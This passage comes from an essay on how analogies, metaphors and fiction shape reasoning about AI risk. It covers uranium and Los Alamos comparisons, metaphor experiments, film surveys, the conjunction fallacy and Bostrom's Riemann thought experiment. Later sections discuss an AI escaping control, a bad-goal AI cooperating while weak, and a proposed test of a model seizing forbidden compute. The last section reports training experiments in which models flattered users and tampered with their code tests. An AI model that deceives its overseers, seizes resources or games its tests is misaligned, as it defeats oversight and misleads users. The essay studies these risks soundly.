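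Yudkowsky's reason for thinking that the connection holds in AI is his prediction about testable tasks, including AI research. His argument depends on that prediction rather than on the uranium analogy, and evidence about AI research can support or undermine it. The rising success of OpenAI's agents at research tasks supports it somewhat.

Some of the known differences support him rather than his critics. Enriched uranium doesn't help to build better enrichment plants, but a capable AI could help to build a better AI. A government or company also has to decide to enrich uranium from 15% to 90%, and few customers want the product, whereas AI companies expect to improve their models because customers pay for better ones. On the other hand, people know how to make a bomb from weapons-grade uranium, while nobody knows what abilities an AI would need to threaten everyone, or how well its developers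 could control it. The comparison is a good reason to monitor AI research closely, but nobody can use it to work out how probable a disaster is.

### Geniuses in a datacenter and the cost of Los Alamos

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* predicted that such AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. The analogy is hard to test because an analogy should draw on a case whose outcome we know, and there has never been a country of geniuses.

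Gautam Mukunda draws an analogy to the Manhattan Project in The Korea Times. During the Second World War, the United States gathered some of the world's best physicists at Los Alamos to design the atomic bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that Los Alamos accounted for 4% of the project's cost of almost $2 billion, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, told Congress in 1945 that scientists were necessary to build the bomb but could not have built it alone.

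These figures are a useful corrective, but a part's share of the cost doesn't measure how much it contributed. A car key costs very little compared with the car, but the car is useless without it. The work behind the other 96% also took some genius, since scientists and engineers had to invent ways of separating uranium and producing plutonium before anyone could build the plants.

The argument is stronger if it is about time. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part takes. Suppose a project takes 100 months, with 4 spent thinking and the rest spent building and waiting. Infinitely fast thinkers would finish in 96 months. If thinking took 90 of the 100 months instead, they would finish in 10.

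How well the comparison works therefore depends on the task. Testing a cancer drug resembles the Manhattan Project because much of the time goes on steps that thinking can't speed up. Proving a theorem doesn't resemble it, because almost all the work is thinking and checking. Improving AI is somewhere in between. Many experiments are just programs, but they need datacenters, which are expensive plants themselves. Mukunda notes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend roughly $760 billion on capital projects this year.

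Amodei anticipated much of this. As Mukunda acknowledges, Amodei asks in his essay how much progress each increase in intelligence produces, and what limits progress when intelligence is plentiful. They disagree about how tight those limits are, and the Los Alamos example can't show who is right about biology.

Mukunda adds that ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that the research workforce behind each doubling of computer chip density has grown more than 18-fold since the early 1970s. This is a good reason not to assume that rapid progress will continue forever. But chip density kept rising because companies hired more researchers, and an AI company can copy its digital researchers as long as it has computers to run them on. So the finding doesn't show when progress would slow down.

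### Stochastic parrots

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). They meant that it strings together pieces of language by how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning". In November 2026, Aaronson used the phrase ironically in the headline of his post about the Riemann proof, but many people on social media took it literally and were indignant on the models' behalf.

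People draw at least two conclusions from comparing a language model to a parrot. One is that the model doesn't understand what it writes. The other is that it can only repeat or rearrange what people have already written, so it can't produce anything both new and correct. The Riemann proof is strong evidence against the second conclusion, since nobody had written a proof for Claude to repeat. A defender could say that Claude rearranged existing ideas, but most mathematicians do that too, and parrots don't produce theorems by rearranging what they hear.

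The first conclusion is harder to test. People say that a parrot doesn't understand "Good morning" because it says the same thing at midnight. They infer a lack of understanding from the parrot's failure to adapt to the situation, but language models adapt what they write far better than that. Parrots may also understand more than this example suggests. The psychologist Irene Pepperberg taught a grey parrot named Alex to answer questions about the colour, shape and number of objects, including objects that were new to him.

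Language models have also changed since 2021. The models that Bender and Gebru described had learned mainly by predicting text, and a false sentence can be as good a training example for that as a true one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has since weakened their argument in mathematics and programming, but less so in other subjects.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a related argument, without the bird analogy, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say that people who claim AI is already generally intelligent are mistaking increasingly sophisticated statistical approximation for intelligence, even when a model correctly solves open problems in mathematics. They are right that success at particular tasks isn't enough for general intelligence, but calling the method statistical doesn't show what it can't do. To show that, they need examples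 of systems failing at unfamiliar tasks. They also emphasise such failures, which would count equally against a system that worked in any other way.

### Whether metaphors change people's minds

A bad analogy matters more if it influences people who never test it. The best-known evidence that this happens is an experiment that the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky reported in 2011. In it, 485 people read a short account of rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were identical in both versions. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of those who read about a beast suggested tougher enforcement, such as more police, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The others suggested social reforms, such as better education.

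Only about 3% said the metaphor had influenced them, and most cited the statistics. In a second experiment, changing the word "beast" to "virus" produced a similar gap, 71% against 54%. The word had no effect when it came at the end of the account, which suggests that the metaphor affects how people interpret the facts they read after it.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect. In 2014 Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers ran four experiments that added a version of the account with no metaphor. In two of them, the researchers also asked participants for their opinions before the reading. They found no difference between the effects of the beast and virus versions. People favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever version they read.

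Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with two more experiments. They found that public opinion about crime had shifted since their first studies, so the old materials no longer measured preferences well. With updated materials, they again found that the metaphor made a difference. The effect may be real, but it is fragile, and it is probably usually smaller than 18 points. It might also be smaller for AI than for Addison, because nobody had an opinion about Addison beforehand.

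In *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues examined the metaphors people themselves choose for AI. They collected more than 12,000 responses over twelve months from a nationally representative US sample and identified 20 dominant metaphors. They used language models to estimate how human-like, warm and competent each metaphor made AI seem. Over the year, human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%. Together, the metaphors and these impressions accounted for about 21% of the variation in people's trust in AI and 18% of the variation in their willingness to use it.

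This shows that metaphors correlate with attitudes, but not that the metaphors cause the attitudes. Someone who has lost work to an image generator may call AI a thief because they already distrust it. To find out whether the metaphor itself changes attitudes, researchers would have to assign metaphors at random, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky did, and ask people about their attitudes again a few weeks later.

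Metaphors may matter more in policy, where a few people choose a law's wording. In a 2023 review, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI, including a tool, a brain and a weapon. He argues that such analogies can affect which problems researchers study, which ones reach the political agenda and how judges apply existing law. His examples from internet regulation make this believable, but case histories can't show what a legislature would have done if everyone had used a different word.

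An analogy can sometimes be tested by measurement. In January 2023, artists who were suing the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion called it a "collage tool", which implies that its pictures contain pieces of their work. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested a closely related claim the same month. They took the captions of 350,000 images that appeared especially often in the training data, had the program generate 500 pictures from each caption, and found about a hundred near-copies of the originals. So the program can reproduce some of the pictures it learned from, but "collage" is a poor description of how it usually works.

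## Separating fiction from evidence about AI risk

Unlike an analogy to a real event, such as Deep Blue's win over Kasparov, a story starts from something its author made up. *The Terminator* often comes up in discussions of AI, sometimes as a warning and sometimes as a reason to ignore one, though few people would cite it as proof that machines will turn on us. Before judging either use, it helps to know what stories about AI contain and how much they affect opinion.

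### What stories about AI contain

People imagined intelligent machines long before anyone could build a computer. In the *Iliad*, from about the eighth century BC, the god Hephaestus has golden attendants with minds and voices. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) describes Talos, a bronze giant in a later Greek epic who patrolled the shores of Crete and threw boulders at invaders. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which the robots destroy their masters.

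*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 fictional and non-fictional works and identifies four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope to live much longer, but fear losing their identity. They hope for a life without work, but fear becoming redundant. They hope machines will satisfy their desires, but fear that people will then stop needing each other. They hope for power over others, but fear the machines will turn on them. Whether each hope turns into its matching fear depends largely on whether people stay in control.

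Authors choose these futures because they make good stories, not because they are probable. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), which draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts, describes what shapes these choices. Stories need conflict, and a world where nothing goes wrong makes a dull story. Films also need actors, so intelligent machines usually get human bodies. And studios prefer to pay for films that resemble earlier successes. The number of robot uprisings in films is therefore a good measure of what sells. A real AI disaster might involve no robots and might give nobody the chance to be a hero.

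### Whether films change what people believe

In 2019 Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots*, reported a British survey of 1,078 people. Those who had heard of AI gave their views on eight claims, one for each hope and fear:

| Hope or fear | What AI might do, in short | Had heard this | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Let us live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
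| Inhumanity | Make us more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease | Do more tasks for us | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | Replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Gratification | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation | Make us prefer its company to people's | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance | Strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
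| Uprising | Let computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

The last three columns count only people who chose one of the three most extreme points on a ten-point scale. The 30 per cent in the last row who thought an "uprising" likely were responding to a claim that computers might become more powerful than people. The claim didn't mention rebellion, so the figure doesn't show that nearly a third of the British public expects one.

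The survey also doesn't show where these ideas came from. A quarter of the 622 people who described AI in their own words mentioned robots, perhaps partly because of films. But only 14 respondents mentioned fiction, and only two named *The Terminator*.

People mention films much more when they have longer to talk. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest for 30 to 60 minutes each, and 50 of them brought up science fiction without prompting. Seven of the eight students who said it hadn't influenced them also brought it up. One student said *The Terminator* had influenced him even though he had never seen it. But most of the students thought that such films exaggerate a small amount of truth, and only two considered them highly realistic.

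*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger survey, of 1,222 Americans in 2020, that looked for a link between films and beliefs about AI. People who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think that AI could take over the world. Whether they thought entertainment showed AI realistically mattered more. Among people with a view on both questions, 42% of those who found it realistic could imagine an affectionate relationship with an AI, compared with 15% of those who didn't. The first group was therefore slightly less than three times as likely to imagine one. The paper's figure of nearly four times is the ratio of the odds.

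The difference in fear was much smaller. About 24% of those who found entertainment realistic thought AI could take over the world, compared with 19% of the others. The paper reports this as a clear result (p = 0.005), but a test on its published counts gives a p-value of about 0.19, so chance alone would produce a gap this large nearly one time in five. The people who found entertainment realistic were also more optimistic about AI's future, which is evidence against the idea that films mainly frighten people.

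These findings are all correlations. Someone may find the film *Her* realistic because they already like the idea of a robot companion. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* says that entertainment strongly shapes how people see AI, and cites a study from the University of Texas at Austin, where Nader and colleagues worked. Their survey can't establish that effect, but an experiment that randomly assigned what people saw could.

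Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter ran a survey experiment on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The weapons analyst Paul Scharre, whom ICDS (2018) quotes, had wondered whether anyone would fear such weapons if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. Young and Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans about the weapons and which science fiction they had watched. As they explain in Good Authority, half answered the questions about films first, so that films would be on their minds. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made a difference. Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect overall. Carpenter had found the same for the label in an earlier survey.

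People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more opposed still if the film questions came first. The first result is a correlation, because viewing habits weren't randomly assigned. Question order was, but its effect appeared only in a small group of enthusiasts after the overall test had found nothing, so other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on that result. The experiment also doesn't settle Scharre's question, because *The Terminator* had been around for more than 30 years by then, and a reminder adds little to what nearly everyone already knows.

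Showing people an entire film is a stronger test. The psychologist Markus Appel and his colleagues showed one group a film with a humanoid robot in a main role and another group a different film. The first group came away with a clearer idea of what humanoid robots are, and effects were still present two weeks later. That clearer idea was associated with a stronger sense of connection to such robots, so this film may have made them seem less alien.

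Non-fiction warnings have a more direct effect. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) describes three experiments with 10,800 people. Those who read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about harms AI is already causing, such as bias. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people worked with an AI to imagine how a policy risk might affect them personally. This made the risks feel closer, but changed attitudes to policy less reliably.

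Together, these experiments suggest that stories change what people can picture more easily than what they think should happen. Stories may still affect how probable people think something is, because people often judge probability by how easily they can picture the event.

### How an invented event starts to look like evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky named this mistake in a 2003 talk and described it in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. Fictional evidence means events in a story that people treat as if somebody had observed them. It usually gets into an argument like this:

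1. An author invents an event because the plot needs it.
2. The audience remembers it, often in more detail than most real events.
3. Someone asks what advanced AI might do, and the event is the first thing that comes to mind.
4. The discussion starts from that event, and people argue about how far reality will differ from it.

A film about AI can narrow a discussion even when everyone involved knows it is fiction. A person who spends an hour explaining why real AI won't build an army of metal skeletons has still spent that hour on one possibility among thousands.

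Yudkowsky points out that even a careful science fiction writer can't turn a story into a forecast, because a forecaster spreads confidence over many outcomes and a storyteller has to pick one. A novel written as a forecast would be unreadable, as in his parody, whose hero enters an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%.

Cameron made *The Terminator* in 1984 because he had an exciting idea and a studio paid for it. He would have made it whether or not AI eventually proves dangerous, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the film should not change anyone's opinion of AI risk.

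Reassuring fiction isn't evidence about AI risk either. Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, appear in a 100-page US Navy report. Dihal, in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, calls this "slightly terrifying" because the laws are a storytelling device. Asimov's plots depend on the laws going wrong, so an engineer who based a safety system on them would be starting from rules designed to fail.

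### Vivid cases and added details

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term "availability heuristic" for judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. In a 1970s study, Americans thought that tornadoes, which get on the news, killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many.

Imagining something can have a similar effect even when everyone knows it is made up. In 1985 Steven Sherman and his colleagues told students about a disease they had invented. Some students had to imagine easy-to-picture symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and then thought themselves more likely to catch it. Others had to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, and thought themselves less likely to catch it than students who had only read the description.

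Some futures are much easier to picture than others, which is a problem for anyone judging AI. More than half of the students whom Vicsek and Pinter interviewed said that a bad future was easier to imagine, and *The Matrix* helped them imagine it. The good futures they described mostly lacked detail and were often little more than a house with better robot vacuum cleaners. How easily they imagined each future depended on which films exist, so it doesn't show which future is more likely.

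Detail also misleads people by making a scenario seem more probable. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. The average answer was 0.14%. Another group gave an average of 0.47% for a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of US-Soviet relations. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because every invasion followed by a suspension includes a suspension. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion makes the suspension easier to understand, and people take that as a reason to think it more probable.

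The rule they broke is simple:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Since P(B given A) can't exceed 1, adding B can never make the story more probable than A alone. Here is how this affects the plot of a film, with probabilities invented for the example:

| What happens | Chance, given the lines above | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system escapes its developers' control | 10% | 10% |
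| It copies itself onto computers around the world | 50% | 5% |
| It takes over an army of robots | 10% | 0.5% |
| People fight the robots and win | 20% | 0.1% |

The full plot of a film is much less probable than its opening premise, because every later event must also happen, but the added detail makes the story more convincing to an audience.

A detailed scenario can still give someone a good reason to raise an estimate. If a reader had assumed that an AI could never leave its developers' computers, and a story describes a route that would work, the reader should now consider an escape more likely than before. The story's whole plot must still be less likely than the escape alone.

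### Dismissing a risk because a film showed it

The table also shows the problem with the opposite error. Suppose someone proves the whole plot impossible, perhaps by showing that no robots of that kind will ever exist. This removes a probability of 0.1%, so the chance that an AI system escapes its developers' control falls from 10% to about 9.9%.

City AM's *Malevolent superintelligence* makes this kind of dismissal. Besides the Riemann scenario, Nick Bostrom is known for imagining a machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. City AM calls this very early science fiction, straight out of Goethe's 1797 poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and floods the house because he can't stop it. The comparison is good, but it doesn't count against Bostrom, because a problem described in fiction can also be real. People do sometimes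 give a machine an instruction and then find that they can't cancel it.

The article also argued that machines showed no hint of general intelligence yet. That objection is relevant because readers can check it against what current systems do. The resemblance to a poem doesn't make the risk less probable, just as *The Terminator* doesn't make it more probable, because both stories would exist whether or not the risk was real.

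Vicsek and Pinter think that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns resemble films. They infer this from interviews and didn't measure it, but it fits what the students told them. Most students put the darkest futures 100 to 200 years away, which lets a person accept that a danger is real without doing anything about it. A few reacted against the gloom of the films and became more positive about AI, so films shaped their views too.

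Bringing up a film is fair only when it is the speaker's sole reason for fearing AI, because pointing this out leaves the speaker with no reason. A listener can then ask for another reason, and should judge it without regard to the film.

### What a thought experiment has to justify

Philosophers and physicists also make up events, and some of them make good arguments. Galileo used one against the old view that heavier things fall faster. He imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. If the old view is right, the light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair is heavier than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. This shows that the old view contradicts itself, without anyone having to tie stones together or drop them.

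People often confuse three things that all involve made-up events:

| | What its author must justify | A fair objection |
|---|---|---|
| Story | Nothing about the real world | It's boring |
| Thought experiment | That the conclusion follows from the assumptions | It doesn't follow |
| Forecast | That the assumptions will probably come true as well | This step is unlikely |

Bostrom's Riemann scenario, in which an AI turns the solar system into computronium, is a thought experiment. The AI even uses the atoms of whoever once cared about the answer. A well-known AI textbook credits a similar example to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field. The argument goes roughly like this:

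1. The AI wants to settle the hypothesis, and nothing else matters to it.
2. More computing power always gives it a slightly better chance of settling the hypothesis, or of being certain that its answer is right.
3. It is able to take whatever matter it needs, and people can't stop it.
4. So it takes all the matter it can reach, including us.

The conclusion follows even if the AI has already found a proof. A mathematician stops checking a proof once Lean and several other checkers have accepted it, but this AI would continue because there is always a minute chance that all the checkers share a bug, and it has no other goal.

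Bostrom's scenario shows that a harmless-sounding goal doesn't make an AI harmless, but not that anybody will build such an AI. A critic might object that no company would give a machine a single goal, or that no machine could overpower everyone. These objections are fair when someone uses the scenario as a forecast, which Bostrom needs other arguments to support, but they don't refute the thought experiment.

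### What the 2026 proof shows about Bostrom's argument

The real proof did no harm, but that isn't evidence against Bostrom's view, because Claude met neither his first assumption nor his third. Anthropic had trained it to do many different things, and it worked on the problem with a mathematician, using ordinary computers. Neither Bostrom nor his critics would have expected such a system to dismantle the planets, so the harmless outcome was about equally probable whichever of them is right and isn't evidence for either side.

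The proof counts against the stronger view that only a machine like Bostrom's could settle the hypothesis. Anyone who believed this must now say either that Claude is such a machine or that the theorem didn't require one, and the second is far easier to defend.

The other claim is that AI systems in general respond to a very hard problem by grabbing whatever would help. Claude's failure in the summer tests this better than its success in the autumn, because the danger in Bostrom's scenario comes from an AI that doesn't yet have the answer and wants more computing power to find it. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, Claude made significant progress on a related problem instead. OpenAI's model also failed on most of the problems it tried before the October release, and none of the reports describes it seizing computers to do better.

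This is good evidence about how today's systems behave with the access they have, but much weaker evidence about how a system would behave if it could take more. A full vault doesn't show that a bank clerk is honest if the clerk never had a key. Bostrom argued that an AI with bad goals might cooperate while it was too weak to do anything else.

If, as that argument assumes, an AI with bad goals and one with good goals would both behave well today, then good behaviour is not evidence that an AI is either safe or dangerous. People who take the scenario seriously need a test on which the two would behave differently. For instance, researchers could give a model an extremely hard problem inside a sealed test system, leave extra computing power within reach but forbid the model to use it, and see whether it does. The model would have to believe that the opportunity was real, which is difficult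 to arrange. Even so, a few hundred such trials would provide more evidence about Bostrom's worry than any number of further theorems.

### A story that got the date right

The short story Myk posted in July 2026 is a harder case because it gave the exact date on which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. Zvi shows that even Claude had put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%. Readers may naturally wonder what else Myk got right.

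Suppose first that a friend had pointed to Myk in July and said, "Watch this one." Someone with no insight might have picked any of the 1,826 days in the next five years. If a guess within a day of the proof counts as a hit, the chance of a hit was 3 in 1,826, or about 0.16%. Someone who knew that the proof would come in the last three months of 2026 had only 92 days to choose from, so their chance was 3 in 92, or about 3.3%. The likelihood ratio is about 20, so the hit would have been strong evidence of insight.

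But nobody pointed to Myk in July. People noticed the story in November because the date matched. If a thousand people with no insight had each published a date, the chance that at least one would match is 1 − (1 − 3/1,826)^1,000, or about 81%, and that person would have got the attention instead. Nobody has counted how many people gave a date for the proof in a post or a story, so nobody can say how impressive the best guess is.

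Fiction's failed predictions are easy to overlook. *The Day Mathematics Fell Out of ChatGPT* (Althöfer, 2026), a comic story from June written with ChatGPT, describes the chatbot losing all its mathematical ability on 17 November 2026. Three days later, Alpöge announced the proof. Althöfer was joking, but if ChatGPT had suffered a long failure that week, people would probably have shared the story as a prophecy.

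A bet is better evidence of foresight than a story, because the two sides fix the terms beforehand and the loser has to pay. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet that a proof would arrive by the end of 2026, and he won $200. As with stories, though, we hear more about the predictions that came true.

Any credit Myk deserves for the date doesn't extend to the rest of the plot. In the story, someone posts an AI's incomprehensible proof that P equals NP on 22 January 2027. In February somebody declares that the halting problem rests on a confusion, Gödel's results are overturned two days later, and a day after that a discovery about the nature of scale lets a leading AI model run on a phone. But the undecidability of the halting problem and Gödel's results are theorems, with proofs that people have checked for about 90 years, so unlike open problems they are already settled. The story was also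 wrong about the length of the Riemann proof. Testing whether Myk can predict dates would require writing down the remaining ones now and counting the misses along with the hits.

### Using fiction to notice possibilities

A story shouldn't change how probable anyone thinks an event is, but it can help people think of events they had never considered and so couldn't have estimated the probability of.

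In his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs that airmen drop by hand and that go on exploding for weeks. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932. The next year he worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might release energy on a huge scale, and he later said that he kept his patent on it secret because Wells had made him see what it could lead to. Wells was wrong about nearly every detail. His novel led Szilard to take the question of an atomic bomb seriously years before most other physicists did, but it gave him no reason to think that one would work. That evidence came from experiments on uranium at the end of the decade.

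Fear can also be useful before anyone knows how large a danger is. Some participants in the Royal Society workshops thought that frightening stories about nuclear power had partly helped by making engineers focus on safety. Hopeful stories also did damage. In 1954 the head of the American atomic agency promised electricity "too cheap to meter", and critics were still quoting him decades later.

Films show people plenty of wars with robots but very little about problems like a hospital slowly losing the ability to check its software's advice. Emilia Javorsky, who works on AI risk, told Scientific American that at first every article about her group's work had a Terminator in it. Some researchers now want writers to produce a wider range of stories, including hopeful ones. This is worth doing because it would show people more possibilities, but films, whether hopeful or grim, aren't evidence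 of which outcomes are more probable.

Once a story has suggested a possibility, these steps turn it into something that people can investigate:

1. State the general claim without the plot.
2. List what would have to be true for it to happen.
3. Look for evidence on each item outside fiction.
4. Look for other routes to the same result, especially ones that would make a poor film.

E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" is about people who live underground, worship the machine that looks after them, and die when it breaks down. The underlying claim is that people may come to depend on a system that nobody can repair. For this to happen, they must stop practising the skills that the system replaces, and those who understand it must retire without training successors. Researchers can look for both. They could ask pilots to fly without an autopilot, or programmers to fix a fault without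 an AI, and see whether their skills have declined. If they have, that result supports the worry without relying on the story.

Experiments can also borrow more directly from fiction. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose simulating a future technology, randomly assigning people to different versions of it and measuring how they behave. For example, researchers could test whether people would obey an AI manager by having some participants work under one for an afternoon and others under a human manager. The results would be real observations, but participants would know the arrangement was temporary and might behave differently in an actual job. Rahwan and colleagues accept that such doubts are serious, and think they explain why experimental scientists have mostly avoided the method.

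### Stories in a model's training data

Stories can also affect AI systems, because language models learn from text that includes a great deal of fiction about AI. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 described an early version that sometimes treated details from made-up scenarios about a deceptive AI as if they applied to itself. The scenarios came from an earlier Anthropic experiment, whose transcripts had ended up in the training data. In another experiment that year, Anthropic's researchers trained a model on invented documents that described Claude as cheating to earn rewards but didn't demonstrate how. The model flattered users more and occasionally tampered with the tests for its own code, though standard further training removed the worst of this behavior. In 2026 Cameron Tice and colleagues, who work outside the large companies, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different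 mixtures of text. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their rate of bad answers from 45% to 9%. The effects shrank after further training but didn't disappear. In the last two experiments, the researchers wrote the documents specifically for the training and used large amounts of them, so the results show that descriptions of AI can influence a model, but not how much existing fiction has done so.
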